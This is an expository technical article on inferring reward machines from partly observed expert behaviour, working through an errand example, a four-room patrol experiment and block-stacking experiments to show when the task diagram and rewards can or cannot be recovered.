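# Recovering the Intended Reward Structure from Partly Observed Behaviour

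## What reward machines are and what it means to recover one

A reward machine is a finite diagram of a task. Each node is a stage of the task, and each arrow out of a node shows an event, the reward for it, and the stage that follows. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first published the idea in 2018, and their *Reward Machines* (2020) is the standard account. Their examples are office errands, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it.

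A person usually writes the diagram. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes this as laborious and prone to mistakes that lead robots to behave in unintended ways. Some researchers therefore try to infer the diagram from recordings of an agent that already does the task well. Recovering a reward machine means working out from these recordings what task the agent was carrying out. How much can be recovered depends on what the recordings contain and on what counts as recovery.

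### Environments, policies and demonstrations

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so earlier rewards count for more. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

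In a simple example, an agent must buy a stamp and then post a letter. It starts at a random one of three places in a square, a shop, a postbox or a bench, and at each step it chooses one of the other two and moves there. A labelling function gives each state a label that names a high-level event: S for the shop, P for the postbox and B for the bench. The starting place counts as the first event. A demonstration is a recorded run of an expert doing the errand, such as one with the labels S, P or B, S, P.

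In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the policy has to be found. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that presumably pursues it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that the problem is inverse because the data contain states, actions and next states but no rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one large practical use, a model of travellers' route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips and that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

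Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They call it degeneracy, meaning that the same observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since every policy is optimal for it. Heuristics can pick one reward function from the set, but the choice then depends on the heuristic rather than the behaviour.

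What an observer can infer also depends on how the expert chooses. A strict expert always takes the best action. A soft expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ),

where Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and λ sets how random the choice is. With λ = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. From these probabilities an observer can work out the differences between the values of actions in the same state, though not the values themselves, as Rawat and Rust show. Every action keeps some probability, so a soft expert sooner or later tries everything that the environment allows. A strict expert does not, and this difference will matter for the bench.

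### Why a task with stages needs memory

Suppose the agent walks from the bench to the postbox. This step should give a reward of 1 if the agent has a stamp, because it completes the errand, and 0 otherwise. A reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state cannot give both rewards. The reward depends on the history or, as *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts it, on the whole trajectory. The right action also depends on the history. At the bench, the agent should walk to the shop if it has no stamp and to the postbox if it has one, so a policy based only on location cannot choose correctly in both cases.

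A reward machine supplies the missing memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, define it as a tuple (U, u₀, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ), in which

- U is a finite set of nodes (they reserve the word "state" for the environment);
- u₀ is the initial node;
- AP is the set of labels, or atomic propositions;
- δᵤ is the transition function, which takes a node and a label and returns the next node;
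- δᵣ is the output function, which takes a node and a label and returns a number, the reward.

For the errand, three nodes are enough.

| Node | S (shop) | P (postbox) | B (bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no stamp | go to u₁, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
| u₁: stamp, letter not posted | stay, pay 0 | go to u₂, pay 1 | stay, pay 0 |
| u₂: letter posted | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |

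On the run B, S, P, the machine stays in u₀, moves to u₁, then moves to u₂ and outputs a reward of 1. On the run P, B, S, it ends in u₁ and has output no reward, because the postbox visit came before the stamp.

The agent's place s and the machine's node u together contain everything the agent needs, so one can treat each pair (s, u) as a single state of a larger process, the product of environment and machine. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is p(s′|s,a) when u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), where L is the labelling function, and zero otherwise. In this product the reward is Markovian again, meaning that it depends only on the current pair and the next event, so ordinary learning methods apply. The policy becomes π(a|s,u). The errand has nine such pairs, but only seven can occur. The agent is never in the shop without a stamp, because it gets one on arrival, and it is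 never at the postbox with a stamp and an unposted letter.

Definitions vary slightly between papers. Toro Icarte and colleagues let several labels hold at once, add terminal nodes that end the task, and, in the general form, let each node output a whole reward function. They call the version that outputs single numbers a simple reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) designates an accepting node and a rejecting node, and makes the reward depend on the pair of nodes that a transition connects. A task automaton is simpler than these, since it marks some nodes as "task completed" and puts no rewards on its edges.

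A reward machine with one node can express any reward that depends only on the present step. With several nodes, it can also express rewards that depend on a finite number of distinctions between histories, provided that regular expressions can describe those distinctions. Reward machines cannot count without limit, so none can give a reward exactly when the agent has posted as many letters as it has bought stamps, with no cap on the number. A standard reward machine also cannot represent a noisy reward, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out, because each edge carries one fixed number.

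### How observation can be partial

With three nodes and three labels, the diagram has nine transitions. Suppose an observer watches the direct run S, P and can see the stage change at each event. The observer learns that S at u₀ leads to u₁ and that P at u₁ leads to u₂. Each of the other seven transitions could lead to any of the three nodes, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to complete the diagram. If the observer also knows that the task ends at posting, the three transitions out of u₂ no longer matter, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 ways, one of which is correct.

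This count is generous because it assumes that the learner can see the stages. In Shehab and colleagues' 2025 paper, the learner sees the environment's states, the actions and the labels, but not the rewards or the nodes. It has to infer a change of stage from a change in behaviour in the same place. In the square, the bench is the only place where the agent can be both before and after buying the stamp, with the letter still unposted. If the expert goes from the bench to the shop after the sequence B, but to the postbox after the sequence S, B, the two sequences must lead to different nodes. Such a pair is a negative example. An observer could therefore detect the effect of buying a stamp only at the bench, which has no function in the task, and a strict expert with a stamp never goes there. In Shehab and colleagues' 2026 paper, the learner doesn't see the labels either. Other methods let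 the learner see the rewards.

Recordings may also be few or short. Ng and Russell distinguish the case in which the observer knows the entire policy from the more realistic one in which it has only a finite set of trajectories. If the stages are again visible, two more runs of the errand, B, S, P and P, S, P, would show what the bench and the postbox do before the stamp, reducing the 81 candidates to 3² = 9. Recordings that stop at the shop contain no information about posting, however many there are. When the learner has to estimate a policy from a handful of choices, a difference in behaviour may also be due to chance.

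The recordings also omit events that the expert avoids. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' office tasks, the agent must bring coffee to the office without stepping on the decorations. Breaking one ends the task without reward, so the true machine has an arrow for broken decorations out of each of its two working stages. A competent agent breaks none, so neither arrow appears in the recordings, and more runs by the same agent would not help. Only a soft or clumsy expert, which sometimes breaks decorations, supplies the evidence. Numerical rewards have the same gap. Rawat and Rust describe a result showing that methods matching the expert's pattern of visits leave the values of actions undetermined wherever the expert does not go.

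A blocked view causes a different problem. If a parked van hides the shop from the observer, the run S, P is recorded as P alone, and the agent appears to have posted a letter without a stamp. An observer who knows about the van can treat the start of the run as missing, but one who does not know has a false observation. This is worse than having no observation, because a learner that fits it exactly must get at least one transition wrong.

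Finally, the environment may be unable to produce an event. Suppose a one-way street lets the agent into the square only at the shop. Every run then begins with S, and the machine leaves u₀ at once, so no recording from this square can show what the postbox or the bench would do in u₀, whoever the expert is. Shehab and colleagues call this partial reachability and distinguish it from partial observability, their term for hidden rewards and nodes. ("Partial observability" also commonly means that the agent cannot see the whole environment. In *Learning Reward Machines*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), the agent sees only the room it is in.) The machine is only partially identifiable when even unlimited data of the same kind would leave several candidates.

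### How a learned machine can fail

A learner that lacks evidence about a transition may leave it undefined. The method in *Learning Reward Machines* defines transitions only for combinations of labels that occur in its recordings, so an event that is new at run time has no entry. Someone must then decide how to treat missing entries, and a natural convention is that unlisted events do nothing. This convention is correct for the errand, because the direct run gives the two arrows that change the stage and the other seven are loops that give no reward. It is wrong for the coffee task, where the designer cared about the decorations, because the learned machine would let the agent trample them and still collect its reward.

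A learner may instead fill the blank incorrectly. Shehab and colleagues require every node to have a transition for every label. Their method gives this requirement and the negative examples to a constraint solver, which returns a complete diagram. Where the evidence doesn't determine an entry, the solver fills in one of the possibilities that the constraints permit, and the finished diagram doesn't show which entries were filled this way. From the run S, P alone, a learner might conclude that P at u₀ leads to u₁, just as buying a stamp does. The sequence P, B, P would then earn the full reward even though the letter has no stamp.

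The learner may also merge two nodes that ought to be separate. This is likely with any method that looks for the smallest machine. Shehab and colleagues' method looks for it by starting with one node and adding more until the constraints hold. For example, a strict expert's recordings might stop when the letter goes into the box. The expert goes from the bench to the shop, from the shop to the postbox, and, if it started at the postbox, from there to the shop. A machine with a single node reproduces all of this if it gives a reward of 1.1 for every visit to the shop, 1 for every visit to the postbox and nothing for the bench. But that machine also describes an agent that wants to go back and forth between the shop and the postbox for ever, with no letter involved. Recordings that continued after the letter was posted would reveal the mistake, because the real agent then has nothing left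 to gain and wanders.

### Irrelevant events, unreached transitions and silent transitions

Whether a gap in a learned machine is harmful depends on what the missing part would have done. An event is irrelevant at a node if it gives no reward and leaves the task in that node, which the diagram shows as a self-loop. The bench is irrelevant at all three nodes of the errand, while the postbox is irrelevant at u₀ but not at u₁. Removing every B from a sequence of labels leaves the machine in the same final node, with the same nonzero rewards in the same order. A specification can therefore omit the bench without losing anything, as long as readers take a missing event to mean "stay in the same node and give no reward".

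An unreached transition is one that the environment or the demonstrations never trigger. With the one-way street, P at u₀ is unreached because of the square, and with a strict expert, B at u₁ is unreached because of the expert. We can't infer from either fact what the transition does. It could be a harmless loop or the broken decoration. If the one-way street later opens and the agent can enter at the postbox, whatever the learner happened to write for P at u₀ takes effect on the first step.

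A silent transition changes the reward or the stage without changing the expert's observable policy. Suppose there were a penalty of 0.2 for visiting the bench without a stamp. A strict expert who enters the square at the bench incurs the penalty and walks to the shop. It would walk to the shop without the penalty too, and in neither case would it ever choose to visit the bench. The observer can therefore see the event many times and still not be able to tell whether the penalty exists. A soft expert would visit the bench a little less often because of the penalty, which would eventually reveal it. A change of stage can also be silent. If sitting on the bench after posting moved the task to a fourth node that also gave no reward, the agent would wander just as before.

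Only an irrelevant event is harmless by definition, because it has no effect on the task. The term "unreached" describes only the evidence, so an unreached event may or may not affect the task. A silent event does affect the task, but behaviour does not show the effect, so in a recording it can look exactly like an irrelevant event.

### What would count as success

The strictest standard requires the recovered machine to have the same diagram as the intended one, up to renaming the nodes. Node names carry no information, so swapping u₁ and u₂ throughout leaves the machine unchanged. Everything else must match, including arrows never seen in use.

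A weaker requirement is that the two machines give the same rewards on every sequence of labels, which Shehab and colleagues call input-output equivalence. Machines with different diagrams can meet it. In one of the domains in *Learning Reward Machines*, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms, and eating it gives a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw three machines for this task that define the same reward signal. One gives the reward when the agent eats the cookie and keeps no useful memory. Another has three nodes, which divide the task into pressing the button and searching each room in turn. The last has four nodes and keeps track of where the cookie can be. Input-output equivalence can therefore be enough when the machine is used to score an agent, but too little when the agent needs the machine to help it remember where to look.

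A weaker standard requires only that the learned machine lead to the right behaviour. The learned machine is policy-equivalent to the true one in the environment where the recordings were made if it produces the expert's observable policy there. Shehab and colleagues' recovery theorem guarantees this kind of equivalence. Machines that give the same rewards on every sequence are always policy-equivalent, but the reverse does not hold. In the fined bench example with a strict expert, a machine without the fine yields the same policy in the square but gives a different reward whenever the agent enters at the bench.

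Matching the expert's policy in a different environment is harder. Rawat and Rust note that rewards that lead to the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can lead to different behaviour under another. Suppose the errand takes place in a town where the short way to the shop leads past the bench, and γ is 0.9. By the short way, the agent reaches the bench on its first step, the shop on its second and the postbox on its third, so posting the letter is worth 0.9² = 0.81. A detour around the bench takes one more step, which reduces this to 0.9³ = 0.729. The learned machine has no fine for the bench, so an agent using it would take the short way. Under the true reward, the fine reduces the value of the short way to 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, so the expert would take the detour.

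## A patrol task in which the machine is recovered exactly

In some tasks a learner can meet the strictest standard of success, which is to recover the same diagram up to renaming. One example is the patrol task in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the preprint of the 2025 journal article discussed above. A robot must visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order, then start again. The learner recovers every transition correctly without seeing the rewards or the nodes. The reward numbers are less certain, because many different sets of numbers produce the same patrol.

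### The building and the expert

The building is a 4-by-4 grid of cells, and each room is a block of four. The rooms form a ring, so A touches B and D but meets C only at a corner. The robot can move up, down, left or right, with a small chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell. The patrol task comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues and needs a machine with four nodes.

| Node | A | B | C | D |
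|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: A is next | go to u₁ | stay | stay | stay |
| u₁: B is next | stay | go to u₂ | stay | stay |
| u₂: C is next | stay | stay | go to u₃ | stay |
| u₃: D is next | stay | stay | stay | go to u₀ |

On the run A, A, A, B, C, the task enters u₁ on the first A, stays there for the next two, then moves to u₂ on B and u₃ on C. For the arithmetic below, suppose that the arrow from u₃ back to u₀ gives a reward of 1 and all other arrows give 0.

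The product of environment and machine has 16 × 4 = 64 cell–node pairs, of which 48 can occur. The robot is never in room A at u₀, because entering A moves the task to u₁. For the same reason, it is never in B at u₁, in C at u₂ or in D at u₃. The robot can therefore be in each room at three of the four nodes, and any two nodes have two rooms in common. In those rooms, an observer can compare the robot's behaviour at the two nodes.

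The expert chooses its policy to maximize

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + λH(π(·|sₜ,uₜ)) ) ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. An expert with this objective is the soft expert of the previous section. The experiments use γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. This expert sooner or later visits all 48 pairs. Exactly one policy maximizes J, as Shehab and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, so a reward machine fully determines how this expert behaves. It would not fully determine the behaviour of a strict expert, which could go from A to C by way of B or D and might have no reason to prefer either.

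### The prefix tree policy

The expert's policy π(a|s,u) depends on the node, which the learner cannot see. The learner can see the labels so far, and these determine the node. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour with a prefix tree policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities for each cell and each sequence of labels that can end there:

π_PTP(a|s,σ) = π(a|s, δᵤ\*(u₀,σ)).

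Here σ is the sequence of labels, including the current cell's label, and δᵤ\*(u₀,σ) is the node that the machine reaches from u₀ after reading all of σ. The name refers to the tree that these sequences form. At depth 6, the learner has the probabilities for all sequences of up to six labels.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies induce the same prefix tree policy. A method that starts from the prefix tree policy cannot distinguish such machines, even with unlimited depth, so it can guarantee at most a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Because the definition covers only label sequences that the environment can produce, policy-equivalent machines may differ on all other sequences.

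### From differences in behaviour to a diagram

The learner uses a short lemma to find the nodes. If the expert's action probabilities in some cell s differ after the label sequences σ and σ′, then σ and σ′ lead to different nodes. This follows from the equation above, because if both sequences led to the same node u, both sets of probabilities would equal π(a|s,u). Each such pair of sequences is a negative example.

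For instance, suppose the robot is in the cell of room A that touches both B and D. After the single label A, it needs B next and tends to move towards B. After A, B, A, it needs C, which it can reach about equally well through B or D, so it is less likely to move towards B. The two sequences must therefore lead to different nodes. The comparison has to use the same cell, since a robot naturally moves differently in different places.

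The lemma works in only one direction. If the robot behaves the same way after two sequences, they may lead to the same node or to different nodes with the same behaviour. The learner never gets direct evidence that two sequences lead to the same node, so it has to work out where each arrow leads by elimination.

The arrow for D at u₃ must lead to u₀, because the robot's behaviour rules out the other nodes. After A, B, C, D, the robot is in room D and leans towards A. After A, D it is in the same room but needs B, and after A, B, A, D it needs C, so the arrow cannot lead to u₁ or u₂. If D left the task in u₃, then A, B, C and A, B, C, D, C would lead to the same node, because C has no effect at u₃. But in room C the robot leans towards D after the shorter sequence and needs A after the longer one.

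In practice, the learner has to settle all the arrows together. Shehab and colleagues turn the problem into one of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of logical conditions. They use an existing solver called Z3. For every node i, label k and node j there is a variable b_ikj, which is true if label k leads from node i to node j. With four nodes and four labels, that makes 64 variables. The conditions are:

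- Determinism: a label leads from a node to at most one node.
- Full specification: every label leads somewhere from every node.
- Negative examples: the two sequences in each pair end in different nodes.
- Non-stuttering (optional): if a label leads into a node, the same label does not lead out of it.

Shehab and colleagues write the third condition using a matrix B_k that collects the variables for each label k, with a 1 in row i and column j if k leads from node i to node j. A vector with a single 1 marks the initial node. Multiplying it by the transposed matrix of each label in turn moves the 1 to the node that the sequence reaches. For a negative example, the two resulting vectors must have their 1s in different positions.

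The search starts with one node, which fails if there is any negative example. With four nodes, each of the 16 entries in the table could name any of four destinations, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, complete diagrams. To list the ones that fit, Shehab and colleagues run the solver repeatedly, excluding each solution it finds. At depth 6, they found six that fit.

All six have the same arrows as the true machine. The solver always numbers the initial node 1, but it can give the numbers 2, 3 and 4 to the other three nodes in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The solver counts these as different assignments of true and false, although they describe the same task.

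Full specification forces the learner to guess where it lacks evidence. This does no harm in the patrol, where all 16 transitions occur and behaviour determines each of them. But suppose the labels also included E, for a locked room that no robot can enter. The solver would still have to choose a destination for E at each of the four nodes. Non-stuttering permits 41 ways of doing so. E changes nothing in only one of them, and in some others entering E restarts the patrol or skips two of its rooms. There would be 6 × 41 = 246 solutions instead of six, all policy-equivalent while the room stayed locked.

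### Finding the reward numbers

The solver's diagram has no rewards on its arrows. To find them, the learner first copies the expert's action probabilities onto the diagram's nodes. The negative examples ensure that the copies never conflict. The learner then solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem on the product, using the method from *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024).

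That method uses the fact that the logarithm of a soft policy is a difference between values. Write V(s,u) for the long-run value of being in cell s at node u, including the entropy terms. For every cell, node and action,

λ log π(a|s,u) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ δᵣ(u,L(s′)) + γV(s′,u′) ] − V(s,u),

where u′ is the node that follows u after the label L(s′). The learner knows the left side and the probabilities p, and must find the rewards δᵣ and the values V. For the patrol, the 48 possible pairs and four actions give 192 linear equations. The unknowns are 16 rewards, one for each node and label, and 48 values.

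Without the restriction to one reward per node and label, the equations would constrain the rewards very little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every choice of the values V gives a reward function that makes the observed soft policy optimal. The form of the reward machine removes most of this freedom but still allows potential shaping, which adds γφ(u′) − φ(u) to the reward on every arrow from u to u′, where φ(u) can be any number for each node u. Potential shaping leaves the soft expert's policy unchanged, and the new rewards still depend only on node and label.

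Suppose φ(u₁) = 1 and φ is zero at the other nodes. The new machine gives 0.9 for entering A at u₀, −0.1 for each further step at u₁, and −1 for entering B. If the robot goes straight from A to B, it gains 0.9 and one step later loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the sum is zero. The sum is also zero if the robot takes longer. The patrol does not change, but someone who read the reward for B on its own would think that the designer wanted to keep the robot out of room B.

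This leaves one number per node free, so the 16 rewards have at least four degrees of freedom. *Learning True Objectives* studies tasks of fixed length, where the policy can reveal more about the rewards. In a 5 by 5 grid with runs of 15 steps, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues found that the policy determined every reward up to one common constant, but only if the robot could sometimes stay in its cell. Shaping changes the policy in such a task because the potential at the last step does not cancel, which gives the robot a reason to end in one place rather than another. The patrol has no last step, so shaping leaves its policy unchanged.

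*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment, rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes on transitions that the expert has zero probability of taking. The soft patroller triggers all 16 transitions, so potential shaping is the only ambiguity here. With room E locked, the learner could also put any reward on the arrows for E. In the patrol, behaviour therefore completely determines only the diagram without its rewards, which Shehab and colleagues call the reward machine model.

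### How much behaviour is enough

A diagram that fits all sequences of up to six labels might still fail on the seventh. Shehab and colleagues' main theorem gives a depth at which this can no longer happen. If the environment has |S| states, the true machine has at most u_max nodes, and the learner knows the prefix tree policy to a depth of at least

|S| × u_max²,

then the machine it returns is policy-equivalent to the true one.

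The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. Suppose the learned diagram fits every negative example up to this depth but fails on a longer one. Then there are two long label sequences, σ and σ′, that the learned diagram sends to the same node, although the expert behaves differently after them in some cell s. Each step of a run gives a triple of the robot's cell, the true node and the learned node. There are at most |S| × u_max × u_max such triples, so a run with more steps than that must repeat one.

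Removing the steps between the two occurrences of the repeated triple leaves a possible run, because the robot is in the same cell at both occurrences. The shortened run still ends in the same cell, true node and learned node. We repeat this for both sequences until no triple occurs twice in either. The expert's behaviour depends only on the cell and the true node, so it still differs between the two shortened runs, but the learned diagram still sends both to the same node. The shortened pair is therefore a negative example within the known depth that the learned diagram violates, which contradicts the assumption that the diagram fits all such examples.

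This argument covers the diagram and the copied policy, but it does not show that a table of rewards exists that makes the copied policy optimal. *Learning True Objectives* points out that a policy may not be optimal for any reward of a restricted form. In the patrol task such a table does exist, because the learned diagram is the true one with different names and the true rewards fit it.

For the patrol, the theorem requires a depth of 16 × 4² = 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. The bound allows for a run that passes through every possible triple before anything new happens. In this building, the robot can reach any node within three labels, and short detours reveal the rest. The difference matters in practice because the robot can stay in its room or enter one of two neighbouring rooms at each step. The number of label sequences therefore roughly triples each time, and would exceed 10¹²⁰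 at depth 256.

A learner can stop early if all the remaining diagrams are policy-equivalent, for example because they are renamings of one another. More depth only adds negative examples, and the true machine satisfies every one of them, so it is always among the candidates. If the candidates are all equivalent, they are therefore equivalent to the true machine. This holds only if the true machine has no more nodes than the diagrams under consideration. If the learner knew only that the patrol had at most five nodes, the six solutions would just be the smallest diagrams that fit so far, and the theorem would require a depth of 16 × 5² = 400.

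### Dropping repeated labels

A robot that lingers in room A produces A, A, A, B where a faster one produces A, B. The difference doesn't matter for the patrol, but both sequences appear in negative examples. The non-stuttering condition let the learner treat sequences that differ only in consecutive repeats as equivalent and keep the shortest, which cut the negative examples at depth 6 from 168,341 to 7,264. The solver's running time fell from 6.97 to 0.81 seconds, and the time needed to write the examples into the solver fell much more. The learner found the true diagram both with and without the condition.

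Such compression is valid if the time spent under a label never affects the stage of the task. *LTL under reductions with weaker conditions than stutter-invariance* (2021), a paper on a logic for describing sequences of events, defines two sequences as stutter equivalent if removing consecutive repeats from each leaves the same sequence. A learner may drop repeats if the true machine sends all stutter-equivalent sequences to the same node. Non-stuttering guarantees this, since the first A may change the node but a second A directly after it cannot.

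In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues compress runs but treat the step as optional. They warn of a mismatch, because a machine learned from compressed runs later has to read uncompressed ones, and they add a constraint to the learning problem to keep the two consistent.

Some tasks depend on duration. Suppose the robot had to spend two consecutive steps in room A before moving on. In the same cell of A, it would then behave differently after A and after A, A, so these two sequences would form a negative example. Non-stuttering requires them to lead to the same node, so no diagram of any size can satisfy both conditions. With exact probabilities, this contradiction would show that the learner's assumption was false. A learner that compressed the runs before estimating the policy would not detect the error, because it would average the two behaviours under the single label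 A.

### An irrelevant event in a hallway

In a second version of the task, Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms. The grid is now 3 by 3, and the hallway has its own label, H. The machine is the same except that every node has a self-loop for H. This makes H an irrelevant event, but the robot can't avoid it because it crosses the hallway on every trip between rooms.

Like the bench in the errand, the hallway has no function in the task but is useful to an observer, because the robot can be there at any stage. Suppose runs may begin in the hallway, and compare the robot's behaviour in one hallway cell after four sequences: H; A, H; A, H, B, H; and A, H, B, H, C, H. The robot tends to move towards A, B, C and D respectively, so the sequences lead to four different nodes. Each sequence ends in H and the diagram has only four nodes, so H leads into every node. By non-stuttering,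 a label that leads into a node cannot lead from it to a different node, so H is a self-loop at all four.

The learner recovered the true diagram, again up to renaming. It learned from evidence that H changes nothing, whereas its entries for the locked room E would have been guesses.

The irrelevant event made the learning problem larger. The shortest sequence that reaches u₃ grew from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C, and Shehab and colleagues used a depth of 9 instead of 6. Even with repeated labels dropped, there were 241,435 negative examples, about 33 times as many as before, but the solver still needed less than three seconds. The theorem's bound fell from 256 to 9 × 4² = 144 because the new building has fewer cells. Although the bound is a guarantee, it is a poor guide to how much behaviour a particular task requires.

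### What the result assumes

This example assumes that the learner receives the correct labels. If rooms B and C instead shared the label X, the runs A, B, B, B and A, B, C, B would both read A, X, X, X and could end in the same cell, but the robot would need to visit C next after the first run and D after the second. Its behaviour would then depend on more than the cell and the label sequence, so no reward machine over these labels could describe the task. Shehab and colleagues' 2026 paper drops this assumption and infers the labels along with the diagram.

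The learner also has to know an upper limit on the number of nodes. Setting this limit higher than necessary increases the required depth. For example, allowing eight nodes for the patrol when four are enough raises the required depth from 256 to 1,024. If the limit is below the true number, the guarantee no longer holds.

The lemma used to find the diagram requires only that the robot's choices depend on its cell and the node. The learner could therefore find the diagram even if the robot patrolled badly, provided that it behaved differently at different stages. The assumption that the expert maximizes reward plus entropy is needed in full when the learner turns probabilities into rewards. The learner must also know λ, because doubling both λ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

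Entropy also makes the data varied. With the reward of 1 per round assumed above, this expert patrols poorly. If we ignore slips, the fastest round takes four steps, through the four cells at the centre of the grid. A robot that is one step away from finishing its first round and then patrols perfectly collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.9. A robot that picks one of its four actions at random at every step collects log 4 ≈ 1.39 in entropy each time, for a discounted total of about 13.9. The optimal policy is therefore to move mostly at random, with a slight preference for the next room. As a result, the robot enters every room at every stage where that is possible, but its behaviour differs only slightly between stages. The learner can use differences of any size here because it knows the probabilities exactly. A learner that had to estimate them from recorded runs would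 need many runs to distinguish a slight preference from chance.

Most of the evidence disappears if a strict expert always starts in room A and never slips. It goes round the four central cells for ever and is in A only at u₁, in B only at u₂, in C only at u₃ and in D only at u₀. Its action depends on the cell alone, so there are no negative examples, and the learner stops at one node. Eight of the 16 transitions, those for entering a room out of turn, never occur. Occasional slips would help a little. A slip from B back into A puts the robot in A at u₂, but a strict robot heading for C may then leave A through B, just as it would at u₁.

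A strict expert also makes the rewards harder to recover. The method in *Learning True Objectives* needs the logarithm of every action's probability, but a strict expert gives most actions a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Other methods face the same difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a maximum-entropy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that keep the expected reward of each action the same. Knowing only which actions are optimal narrows the reward less, because it permits any change that leaves the same actions optimal. For the one-node diagram, a strict expert's endless circuit is optimal only if every room gives the same reward, since otherwise the robot would do better to stay in the best room. Under the learned machine, every route would then be equally good.

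Letting the runs begin in any room helps only slightly. A robot that starts in B goes to A, whereas one that has come to B from A goes on to C, so the sequences (B) and (A, B) form a negative example. Two nodes are enough to explain this, one for before the first visit to A and one for afterwards. One reward table that fits this diagram gives 1 for the first visit to A and nothing after that. The learner would then infer from a flawless patrol of four rooms that the task was to reach A once.

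## Block stacking tasks in which different machines fit the same behaviour

The learner could separate all four stages of the patrol because the robot moved differently at each one. In two further experiments by Shehab and colleagues, a robot rearranges blocks and such differences are rare or absent. In one task, a wrong machine still fits the demonstrations until the learner has a million of them. In the other, the robot should also avoid one arrangement of the blocks, and the learner puts success and failure into the same node. Observing more behaviour of the same kind cannot correct that mistake.

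### Three arrangements in order

The robot has three blocks, one green, one yellow and one red, and room for three piles. At each step it chooses a pile to take the top block from and a pile to put it on, so there are nine actions. Each action's outcome is deterministic. The blocks can be in six orders, and there are ten ways to divide each order among the piles, so the environment has 60 states.

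The robot must build three arrangements, X, Y and Z, in that order. In X, all the blocks are on the first pile, with green under yellow and yellow under red. All other arrangements share the label I, for "intermediate". The true machine has three nodes. Building X at u₀ leads to u₁, building Y at u₁ leads to u₂, and building Z at u₂ gives a reward of 1. Any other event leaves the machine at the same node, so a robot that rebuilds X after Y still needs only Z.

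When the learner had the expert's exact action probabilities for sequences of up to nine labels, the solver found two solutions. Both matched the true diagram and differed only in how u₁ and u₂ were numbered.

A real observer has recordings rather than exact probabilities, so in the journal version of the paper, Shehab and colleagues also simulated 20-step demonstrations and estimated the probabilities by counting the robot's choices. The last column below gives half the number of solutions because each diagram appears twice, once under each numbering.

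| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Solutions | Different diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 1 |

The first few thousand demonstrations rule out most of the candidates, but increasing the number from 5,000 to 100,000 rules out no more. The increase gives the learner more than 1,600 additional negative examples, and both remaining diagrams are consistent with all of them.

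### The last rival

The two diagrams differ in one arrow. In the true machine, X at u₂ leaves the task in u₂. In the rival, it leads back to u₁, so a robot that rebuilds X after Y has to build Y again.

To rule out the rival machine, the learner has to observe the robot in arrangement X at both stages. The robot needs Y next after the single label X, but Z after the sequence X, I, Y, I, X. If it moves differently in the two cases, the two sequences form a negative example, which the rival machine violates because it sends both sequences to u₁.

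The second sequence is rare because rebuilding X never helps. The robot enters X by putting the red block on the yellow one, and red is then the only block it can move. If red needs to go on another pile, the robot could have put it there directly. A strict expert heading for Z would therefore never pass through X, and no number of its demonstrations would settle the question. The soft expert sometimes makes the detour by chance, but it must do so often enough, in runs of 20 steps, for the learner to distinguish a difference in its moves from noise. This is probably why the last rival had not been ruled out after 100,000 demonstrations.

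Someone who read the rival diagram would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted X gone for good once Y was finished, or that rebuilding X spoils the work. This mistake would hardly affect a robot that used the rival to plan, since an efficient robot doesn't return to X under either machine, but it would affect anyone who used the rival to score other robots. For example, a clumsy run with the labels X, Y, X, Z (intermediate steps omitted) earns 1 under the true machine and 0 under the rival.

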